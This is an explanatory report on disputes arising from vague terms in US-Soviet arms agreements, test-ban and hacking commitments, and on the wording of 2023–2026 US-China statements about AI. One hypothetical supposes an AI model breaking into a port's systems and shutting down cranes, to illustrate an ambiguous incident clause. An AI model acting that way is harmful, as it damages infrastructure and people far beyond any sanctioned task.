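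## Which other agreements were strained by undefined or badly defined terms?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on offensive missiles on 26 May 1972, the same day as the ABM Treaty, and were soon arguing about its wording too. Similar disputes followed over a later missile treaty, a radar in Siberia, the ban on nuclear tests and a promise about computer espionage. In some of these disputes a government used a gap in the text, as Norland did with "heavy", but in others the government mostly hid what it was doing, and better wording would have changed little.

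### SALT I and the "heavy" missile

The offensive agreement, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) I Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for five years. American negotiators also worried about missile size, and wanted to keep missiles like the Soviet SS-9 out of the silos of the far smaller SS-11. Article II, as printed in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* (1972), therefore forbids either side to convert launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it defines neither word.

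The American delegation sought a limit on missile volume, but the Soviet delegation refused. On the last day of the talks, the Americans read out a unilateral statement that the United States would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light ICBM, the SS-11, which was roughly 70 cubic metres. The Soviet delegation disagreed and maintained that the agreement needed no common definition.

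The two sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of silos "significantly", which they defined as by more than 10 to 15 percent. But a silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 percent wider adds about 32 percent to its volume, and making it 15 percent deeper as well brings the total increase to about 52 percent. The text did not settle whether a country could do both. The next treaty, SALT II, closed this gap by capping the increase in volume at 32 percent.

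In April 1973 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-19, a missile much larger than the SS-11. American intelligence needed time to work out its volume, and officials then debated how to respond. In early 1975 they raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled compliance questions. The State Department later conceded that the SS-19's size did not violate the SALT I agreement, in a report reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

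Sidney Graybeal, who had questioned Karpov about future missile defences in 1971 and later served as the American commissioner, told the senators that the Soviet delegation had rejected the definition because it knew exactly how large the SS-19 would be. A Soviet adviser had even mentioned a larger missile to an American adviser. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that such gaps were deliberate and followed from Soviet strategic interests. Graybeal's account supports that view of the SS-19, but it also means that the American government knew about the gap when it signed. He said that nobody should have imagined that the limit on silos would keep the SS-19 out.

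But some official explanations had given Congress the impression that the American statement set the line between light and heavy missiles. Graybeal was later asked whether the SS-19 at least violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". He answered that a statement by one side does not bind the other, and that the "spirit of the agreement" was "an American invention".

In 1979, SALT II finally defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM either side had already deployed. (Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads and of the equipment that releases and aims them.) By then the heaviest light ICBM was the SS-19, so the missile that had caused the dispute became the upper limit for light ICBMs.

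The Soviet Union used the vagueness of "heavy" to do what the United States had hoped to prevent. Whether this was compliant defection depends on whose view of Article II's purpose counts. If the purpose was to stop Soviet missiles from growing, the SS-19 defeated it. But the Soviet government had openly refused to accept that purpose, which makes its conduct easier to defend than Norland's.

### SALT II and the SS-25

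SALT II allowed each country to test and deploy one "new type" of light ICBM, and this time the drafters set numerical limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), a missile was new if it differed from every ICBM tested by 1 May 1979 in number of stages or kind of fuel, or by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but from 1982 both governments treated it as a political commitment.

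In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24 and declared it the one new type of missile it was allowed under SALT II. A few months later it began testing the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile with a single warhead. The Soviet government described the SS-25 as a modernized version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The American arms control agency responded that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Akhromeyev replied that the United States had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

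The Soviet Union did not publish the specifications of its missiles, so the United States had to calculate them from test flights. Moderate errors could have greatly exaggerated the difference between the SS-13 and the SS-25. If American analysts had put the SS-13's throw-weight 16 percent too low and the SS-25's 20 percent too high, a true difference of five percent would have looked like one of 50 percent. Steven E. Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, reported that the United States knew less about the SS-13 than about newer missiles, because the SS-13 was old and the Soviet Union had deployed few of them. He wrote that "the treaty is clear; the evidence is not", and so called the affair a dispute about facts.

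A vague rule elsewhere in the treaty had helped make the evidence unclear. During a test flight a missile radios data to the ground, and each country listened to the other's signals. SALT II let both sides encode these data unless the encoding impeded verification, and it left each side to judge when that happened. American negotiators had not asked for a full ban, partly because they expected a refusal and partly because a detailed rule would have revealed what American intelligence could intercept. Soviet encoding rose sharply from about 1981 and was heaviest on the SS-25. The Soviet Union could use the vague encoding rule to withhold the measurements needed to check compliance with the precise five percent rule.

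The Reagan administration had another argument that avoided part of this problem. For missiles of existing types with one warhead and an aiming device, SALT II required the warhead to make up at least half of the throw-weight. This rule kept a country from testing a missile with one small warhead when the missile had room for several. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) concluded that the SS-25 did not meet this requirement. The administration could therefore claim a violation whether the SS-25 was an existing type or a new type beyond the number allowed, but the argument about existing types still relied on American estimates of weight.

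In October 1985, Defence Secretary Weinberger confirmed that the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-25 missile and called it an "unquestionable violation" of SALT II, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. By June 1986 he counted 72 of the missiles. By then Reagan had cited Soviet violations as a reason to exceed the treaty's numerical limits, and the United States exceeded them that November.

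The 1991 START treaty provided better evidence. It recorded throw-weights as "agreed" data, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains. It listed 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, or two thirds more. START did not measure throw-weight in quite the same way as SALT II, so the figures are not conclusive, but they make the Soviet defence hard to believe. The SS-25 was probably a plain violation of SALT II that lasted because the United States could not prove it.

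The definition of a new missile remained in dispute. Edward Rowny, an American general and arms control adviser, recalls in the Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that in 1991 Soviet negotiators still did not want throw-weight to count in deciding whether a missile was new.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the "periphery" of a country's territory, but its Agreed Statement F allowed large radars anywhere if they served to track objects in space or to verify arms control agreements. The Soviet government said that its Krasnoyarsk radar would track satellites and was not an early-warning radar. It did not claim that the station was on the periphery.

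The exemption depended on a radar's purpose, but a radar that can track a satellite can often track a warhead too. Miller called Statement F a defect in the treaty because it gave a country legal grounds to build in its interior the same radars that Article VI restricted to its edge. He warned that the Soviet reading could lead to a whole network of such stations. In March 1984, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the dispute was essentially about interpreting intent.

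American officials based their case on what they could observe, and set it out in instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty, published in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*. The radar faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, and its antenna pointed towards the horizon, where missiles first appear, rather than up into space. It closely resembled radars that the Soviet side had itself described as early-warning stations, and it filled a major gap in their coverage. It would rarely have had useful satellites in view, and the Soviet Union had better radars for tracking them. These points did not prove what Soviet planners intended, but together they left the official Soviet explanation with very little support.

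The United States relied on the same exemption. In 1973 it began building a large radar on Shemya Island, at the far end of Alaska's Aleutian chain, and in 1975 the Soviet Union asked whether this was a forbidden missile defence radar. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the United States answered that the station was for verification, space tracking and early warning. Because Shemya is on the edge of American territory, the United States had a much stronger case than the Soviet Union had for Krasnoyarsk. Still, both governments wanted others to accept their word about a radar's purpose.

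The United States demanded that the Soviet Union demolish the buildings at Krasnoyarsk and blow up their foundations. Its delegation had orders not to accept the removal of equipment alone, or a trade for American radars in Greenland and Britain. Work at the site had already slowed. In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the station, and on 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station had violated the ABM Treaty. Former Soviet officials have since explained that the radar was meant to warn of missiles and that a lawful site further north would have cost far more.

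Krasnoyarsk was therefore not compliant defection, because although the Soviet reading of Statement F was defensible, the Soviet statement about the radar's purpose was false. The purpose test helped the Soviet Union because it made the dispute depend on Soviet plans for the radar, which only Soviet officials knew, rather than on its location, which any satellite could photograph. This delayed the Soviet concession until 1989, six years after the United States first raised the matter.

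### The test ban and "nuclear explosion"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bars its parties from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it does not define a nuclear explosion. The ban clearly covers large tests, but it is unclear whether it covers the smallest experiments.

When an atom of plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The material is subcritical if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, so the reaction dies out, and supercritical if each causes more than one, so the reaction grows. Weapons scientists can squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives while keeping it subcritical. In a hydronuclear experiment, they let it become supercritical for an instant, and the nuclear reaction releases less energy than the explosives do.

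The United States had also used this uncertainty. During the moratorium on nuclear tests that it observed from late 1958 to 1961, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran a series of hydronuclear experiments, none with a nuclear yield above half a pound of TNT. The US government did not regard these as nuclear tests.

In the 1990s negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the nuclear powers at first wanted to exempt small explosions but could not agree on how small. The United States wanted a limit equivalent to about four pounds of TNT, while France wanted to allow a hundred tonnes or more. In August 1995 France and then the United States proposed to allow no yield at all, and Britain, Russia and China came to support this position, now called the zero-yield standard. No country could meet it literally, because some atoms in any piece of plutonium are always splitting. The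 United States interprets it as a ban on every self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, which rules out hydronuclear experiments but allows subcritical ones. The State Department says the negotiators deliberately left out a definition because a technical list of permitted activities might have created loopholes.

The understanding therefore rests on the negotiating record and on public statements. Some American critics doubt this is enough. In 2009 several members of a congressional commission on nuclear strategy argued that, without a definition, other countries could follow a looser standard while the United States kept to a strict one. But Russian and Chinese officials have publicly described the ban in terms that rule out hydronuclear tests. A Russian official told his parliament during the 2000 ratification debate that such tests would contradict the treaty.

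The accusations grew sharper in 2019. In May, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to zero yield. In June, his agency dropped the qualifier and said that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. The State Department repeated the finding in 2020, but added that it did not know how many supercritical experiments, if any, Russia had carried out in 2019. It raised only concerns about China, based on activities such as extensive digging and the use of explosive containment chambers at the Lop Nur test site. Russia and China both denied any breach.

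In October 2025 President Trump ordered American tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries, though his energy secretary soon said the planned work would involve no nuclear explosions. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China denied the accusation. The organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network reported that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, on 22 June 2020. They were far below the level of about 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a test, and the organization said it could not determine their cause from these data alone.

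An explosion of hundreds of tonnes would violate the treaty on any reading, so if the charge against China is true, the missing definition would not have helped China claim compliance. The charge against Russia concerns much smaller yields, where the definition might matter, but Russia has denied producing any yield rather than claiming that small ones are allowed. From outside, a hydronuclear experiment in a steel chamber looks much like a lawful subcritical one, and a more precise definition would not change that. Inspectors might find out more, but the treaty provides for inspections only once it is in force. It still needs ratification by several states, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

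Even if everyone accepts zero yield now, a government that later wanted to resume small tests could use the vague text to announce a looser reading, as the Reagan administration did with the ABM Treaty. Opponents would then have to argue from the record instead of pointing to a clause.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a political commitment that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The commitment did not cover ordinary spying, so it would not have forbidden the theft of some 22 million people's records from the US federal personnel office. The United States had disclosed that theft over the summer, and officials blamed it on China.

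The words about intent reflected an American distinction between spying for national security and spying for profit. The United States had an interest in this distinction because documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown that American intelligence entered the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company. American officials answered that they did not pass trade secrets to American firms. Like the Soviet defence of Krasnoyarsk, this defence depended on purpose, which outsiders could not check.

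China's position is even harder to judge, because the state owns many of its large companies. If its hackers steal the design of a jet engine, the air force may want it to learn how a rival's aircraft performs, and a state-owned manufacturer may want it to build the same engine for airliners. The promise did not specify whether a theft with both purposes would break it, or which purpose had to come first.

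Intrusions did fall, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported on 72 groups it believed were based in China. It had seen them active in about sixty networks a month in early 2013, but in fewer than ten by May 2016. FireEye mentioned several other possible causes. Xi was reorganizing the army and bringing its hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption may have discouraged officers from stealing secrets to sell. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers by name in May 2014, and the Obama administration had threatened sanctions shortly before the summit.

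The count may also have fallen because the hackers became harder to detect. FireEye observed only part of the world's networks, and noted that the remaining groups were more focused and still successful. Within a month of the promise, another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the announcement. CrowdStrike inferred a commercial motive from the choice of targets, which is reasonable but does not prove who would have received the data.

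The promise probably helped to extend a decline that pressure and Chinese domestic politics had started. It is hard to credit the promise with more than that, because the largest fall came before it.

By late 2018 American officials thought China's restraint had ended. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies that manage computer systems for other firms, allegedly on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general accused China of breaking its promise. A 2021 indictment addressed intent more directly. It alleged that officers of the same ministry had directed thefts that included information meant to help state-owned companies win contracts abroad, such as railway projects. China called the accusations fabricated.

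Like Russia over nuclear tests, China denied the conduct, rather than arguing that the thefts were permitted because they served national security. A state that can plausibly deny a theft does not have to explain its purpose. If an accuser proves who broke in, the clause on intent still helps the state, because the accuser must also prove the motive.

### Gaps in wording and concealment

| Dispute | What was undefined or hard to establish | Kind of gap | State accused | What mainly protected the conduct |
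|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-19 | Where "heavy" begins | Vagueness | Soviet Union | The wording |
| SS-25 | Whether throw-weight had grown by over 5% | Clear rule, hidden facts | Soviet Union | Withheld data, helped by a vague rule on encoding |
| Krasnoyarsk | What the radar was for | Test of purpose | Soviet Union | A false account of the purpose |
| Nuclear tests | What counts as an "explosion" | Vague text, clearer shared understanding | Russia and China | Concealment, if the charges are true |
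| Commercial hacking | Why a state stole data | Test of purpose | China | Denial, with the wording in reserve |

Of these cases, only the SS-19 closely resembles Norland's launchers. The United States could measure the missile but could not establish a violation, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American standard. States that conduct low-yield nuclear tests or hacking rely mainly on a low chance of being noticed or identified, so a sharper definition would do little without better monitoring.

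Purpose tests fall in between. They look precise because a lawyer can state exactly what they forbid, but they make compliance depend on the accused state's purpose, which that state knows best. Krasnoyarsk shows that a state relying on such a test for its defense can still fail. The radar was a huge, fixed object whose shape and direction revealed its function, and American officials could cite the same few facts for years. Stolen files provide no comparable evidence of the thief's purpose.

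Moscow and Beijing look like the only offenders in the table partly because it lists accusations, and most of those came from Washington. The American record also includes the secret experiments at Los Alamos and the broad reading of the ABM Treaty. American accusations varied in quality. In December 1985, Reagan found "a pattern of Soviet noncompliance" in a report quoted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. A presidential advisory committee had listed 17 cases of Soviet cheating in 1984, but Miller found that few involved broken treaty obligations. Most were departures from the spirit of an agreement or from plans that the Soviet Union had announced on its own.

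The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 under any reading of its terms, so it did not depend on vague wording. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. This test also depends on purpose, and a government could argue at length about whether a small stock of anthrax serves vaccine research. But soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded a secret programme that prepared smallpox and plague for use as weapons. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people and operated partly under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine organization.

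The programme relied on secrecy and false accounts. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In February 1985 the White House correctly concluded that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, but the same document accused it of supplying toxins for attacks in Laos and Cambodia, a charge that later scientific work largely discredited. Because the convention provided for no inspections, other governments had no good way to tell which accusation to believe. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

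Unlike the Soviet Union, the United States later relied on the convention's wording to defend a project of its own. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without any live agent, to learn how well it would work. The convention forbids weapons designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, but American officials maintained that the project was defensive and therefore lawful. Some government lawyers had reportedly doubted that it was lawful.

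## What exactly have the United States and China said to each other about AI?

The American and Chinese governments made statements about AI after six meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. Each government published its own readout or list of results, or had an official describe the outcome to journalists, so none of the statements is a joint text. They are political commitments at most, not treaties, and some only record what one leader proposed.

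| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Readout | Readout | Plan for government talks on AI |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Readout | Readout | First round of talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Readout | Readout | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Treasury secretary's remarks | Spokesperson's remarks | Plan for new government talks |
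| Washington, September 2026 | Fact sheet | List of results | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Treasury secretary's remarks | Readout | Human control of AI, with military use in the American account only |

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the two governments. The Chinese readout listed a government dialogue on AI among the results but did not tie it to risk.

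The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and neither side announced a commitment afterwards. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. American officials later said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

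That August, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted that the Chinese press release pointed to a second round of AI talks. The second round never happened, and the Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In 2026, before that autumn's summits, Asia Society still called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

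The Lima sentence is stronger than anything before it because both governments published it in nearly the same words, so neither can easily deny having accepted it. Its subject is also fairly narrow, since a decision to use a nuclear weapon is a specific event and few people would argue about whether one had occurred. But the sentence does not cover the steps before that decision. A state could let an AI system interpret radar signals and recommend a launch, and still claim compliance as long as a person gave the order. The sentence also does not specify how much that person must know or be able to question. Both readouts added that the two countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner, a standard so loose that almost any programme would meet it.

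### The Beijing summit and the talks before Washington

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke of promoting the technology's development and improving its governance. That month Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a more specific aim, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, Quartz (2026) reported.

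The two governments were therefore already describing the purpose of the AI talks differently. Their accounts differed on other subjects too. According to a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, both governments agreed in Beijing to seek "strategic stability" but did not define it the same way. The commentary also noted that the White House fact sheet on the summit named rare earths as a concern, while China's main readout did not. So a topic's absence from one government's account is only weak evidence that the leaders did not discuss it.

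The first substantial exchange on AI seems to have taken place in September, at trade talks the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That would have set at least a rough threshold for giving a warning, but the AI passages the two governments published a few days later contain none.

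### The two September texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American government released a fact sheet late on the evening of 25 September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published a list of eight results on 26 September, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces in full. Three sentences in the fact sheet, about the dialogue and the incident channel, closely match the three sentences on AI in the Chinese list. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sets.

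| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
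| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The US and Chinese texts from September have their sentences in the same order and share most of their words. Officials probably agreed on one passage, which each government then adapted. This makes the two texts the closest the governments have come to a joint text on AI since Lima, although nobody has published a common original. The International Law Commission's draft guidance on non-binding agreements covers written agreements, and lawyers could reasonably dispute whether two matching lists count as a written agreement.

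Some of the differences are trivial. Each government names its own country first, as diplomats usually do. "Established" suggests that the dialogue already existed on 25 September, while "agree on the establishment of" suggests that it still had to be set up, but this difference doesn't change what the two sides have to do.

The difference over the date could matter slightly more. A meeting on 20 October would have fit the American wording, "by November", but not the Chinese wording, "in November". A meeting on 20 November would fit the Chinese wording, but it would fit the American wording only if "by November" means by the end of the month. If it means before the month begins, no date satisfies both texts. Neither government seems at all likely to accuse the other over this, because both plainly expected to talk again soon.

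The word "exchange" leaves more room for interpretation. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place, presumably at the trade talks. If discussing AI during trade talks counts, so might a phone call between ministers or a brief conversation between the presidents. The Chinese-language version may require slightly more. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026) refers to the next *duihua*, the same word it uses for the dialogue itself.

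It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on 11 November that Bessent had said the dialogue was newly established and the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. By 5 December neither government seems to have reported a separate session. But Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Xi raised AI. The wording would allow either government to call that conversation the promised exchange.

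### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese list does not contain the term.

When a journalist asked about it on 26 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China attaches importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term", and that countries could keep talking and "seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Foreign Ministry's Chinese original, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), distances China from the term a little more clearly by describing it as the American side's *tifa*,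 or way of putting something.

The reply avoids contradicting the White House, but a government that had adopted the term would probably have answered differently. It would have little need to respect the other side's choice if it had made the same one, or to look for a consensus that already existed. Xi was also still saying "AI" in November. He may have agreed in private and his officials then declined to follow, or Trump may have mistaken a polite answer for agreement. Either way, within a day of the summit ending, the two governments gave incompatible impressions of what their leaders had decided, on a point where neither had anything to lose.

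"SI" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese one currently cover the same technology, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. This could cause confusion, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. The two senses are already getting mixed up. Sputnik expanded Bessent's "SI" to "superintelligence", in one word, and a reader who knew only the older sense would take the new dialogue to be about machines cleverer than any human.

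Suppose that in 2030 an American model that is no better than people at most tasks breaks into a Chinese port's computers and shuts down the cranes. China complains that nobody used the channel to warn it. An American official under a later president replies that the United States promised a channel for "SI incidents", and that this model was not superintelligent. The ambiguity would have let the United States withhold the warning and still claim compliance.

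It would be a poor argument to say that "SI" means something narrower than "AI". The White House announced "SI" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", so the American government's usage in September 2026 would count against the narrower meaning. But the broad reading of the ABM Treaty was also poor, and the Reagan administration still endorsed it 13 years after the treaty was signed. The United States has most of the opportunity to make this argument, because the Chinese text uses the ordinary, wider term. The two governments could remove the problem by both publishing a sentence that says "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing.

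The word "incident" is likely to cause more trouble than either name, because it appears in both texts and neither government has defined it. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

American officials also limited the commitment in advance. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Like the American statement on heavy missiles in 1972, this is one government's view of the bargain and does not bind the other. But the statement makes it harder for China to claim later that the United States had accepted more than talks and a way to send warnings.

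### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent, just back from the trip, told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement about military AI. The fullest report is AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

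- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without "a human being involved".

The first promise covers every military decision, the second covers only major actions, and the third covers only the launch of a major operation. The table shows how each would apply to three invented cases, on the assumption that a person who only switched a system on beforehand does not count as involved in what it does later.

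| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launch of a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires by itself at an incoming missile | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A general orders a bombing campaign and an AI system picks each target | Forbidden | Disputed | Allowed |
| An AI system starts a large missile strike by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

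The first version is broad but not especially vague. Neither country is likely to keep it, because both navies already have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and no crew could approve each shot in time. Read literally, it would also require a person to be involved when an AI system chooses a route for a supply truck. The two versions with "major" are more realistic but much vaguer. A strike with 500 missiles is major and a single warning shot is not, but a government could argue either way about sinking one patrol boat or a cyberattack that blacks out a city for an hour.

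Bessent gave the first two versions in a single sentence, so a lawyer would try to reconcile them. If humans must take part in every decision, a separate rule against autonomy in major actions adds nothing. The second rule could have a purpose if "involved" required very little. For most decisions, it might be enough for a person to have set the general rules, while for major actions a person would have to make the decision. This resembles Sofaer's argument that Agreed Statement D would be redundant unless the main text of the ABM Treaty covered less than it seemed to.

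Bessent's sentence is too loose to support such a close reading. He was speaking off the cuff about the results of a trip, and he is a finance minister, not an arms negotiator. He may have meant all three phrases to mean the same thing. But the American side does not seem to have published a written version of the agreement, so anyone who wants to know what Trump accepted has to start from a television interview. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

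Press reports already differ on its scope. The Reuters headline refers to military AI decisions in general, without the word "major". Udinmwen's headline refers to "major military strikes", which is close to Bessent's narrowest version.

### The Chinese readout of Shenzhen

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi proposes that the two countries strengthen coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention weapons, military decisions or an agreement about either.

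Xinhua's account presents human control of AI as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement. It gives what Xi thought the countries "should" do and reports no answer from Trump, whose quoted remarks concern Taiwan and the relationship in general. Where the leaders reached an agreement, Xinhua reported it as one, as with an "action plan" for the relationship that "the two sides agreed to map out".

Bessent's account may still be accurate. Xinhua's readout is short, and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publicize a promise that affects their armed forces. Xi had already accepted in Lima that humans should control nuclear decisions, so his agreeing to a wider version would not be surprising. But the two governments did not publish a shared sentence after Shenzhen, whereas they had done so after Lima.

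The accounts agree only on the general idea that people should keep some authority over AI. Xi's phrase covers both civilian and military AI but requires nothing specific, while Bessent's phrases are closer to a rule but concern only armed forces. Each government can therefore cite the version that suits it. If China fielded drones that attacked without human approval and the United States protested, Chinese diplomats could reply that their readout contains no military promise. American officials could defend similar drones by arguing that no single drone attack is a "major military action".

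Other reports add little. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that phrase appears in neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's reported remarks. It also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That view doesn't rule out a bilateral promise about weapons, but it suggests that he would want to keep such a promise narrow. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the military understanding in writing.

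### Terms from the wider debate

The terms "frontier model", "meaningful human control" and "loss of control" do not appear in the passages on AI that the two governments published after these six meetings, or in Bessent's reported remarks on Shenzhen. The phrase "human control" appears in the Lima readouts and in the Chinese readout of Shenzhen. The nearest official equivalent of "frontier model" is "advanced AI systems", in the American readout of Woodside. Xi's wish that AI remain under human control implies a worry about losing control, but he did not describe what that would look like.

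All three terms come from the surrounding debate. Journalists and scholars often describe the talks as being about frontier AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the subject as the risks of "increasingly powerful frontier models". Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, refers to incidents involving "frontier AI systems" in the essay *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). "Meaningful human control" comes mainly from UN discussions on autonomous weapons, and "loss of control" from research on AI safety.

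The two governments have accepted some related language in larger groups. In November 2023, two weeks before Woodside, both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement by 28 countries and the European Union that refers to risks at the "frontier" of AI and to unintended "issues of control". Domino Theory reports that both also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in 2026. A negotiator could borrow from these texts, but neither is a promise the United States and China made specifically to each other.

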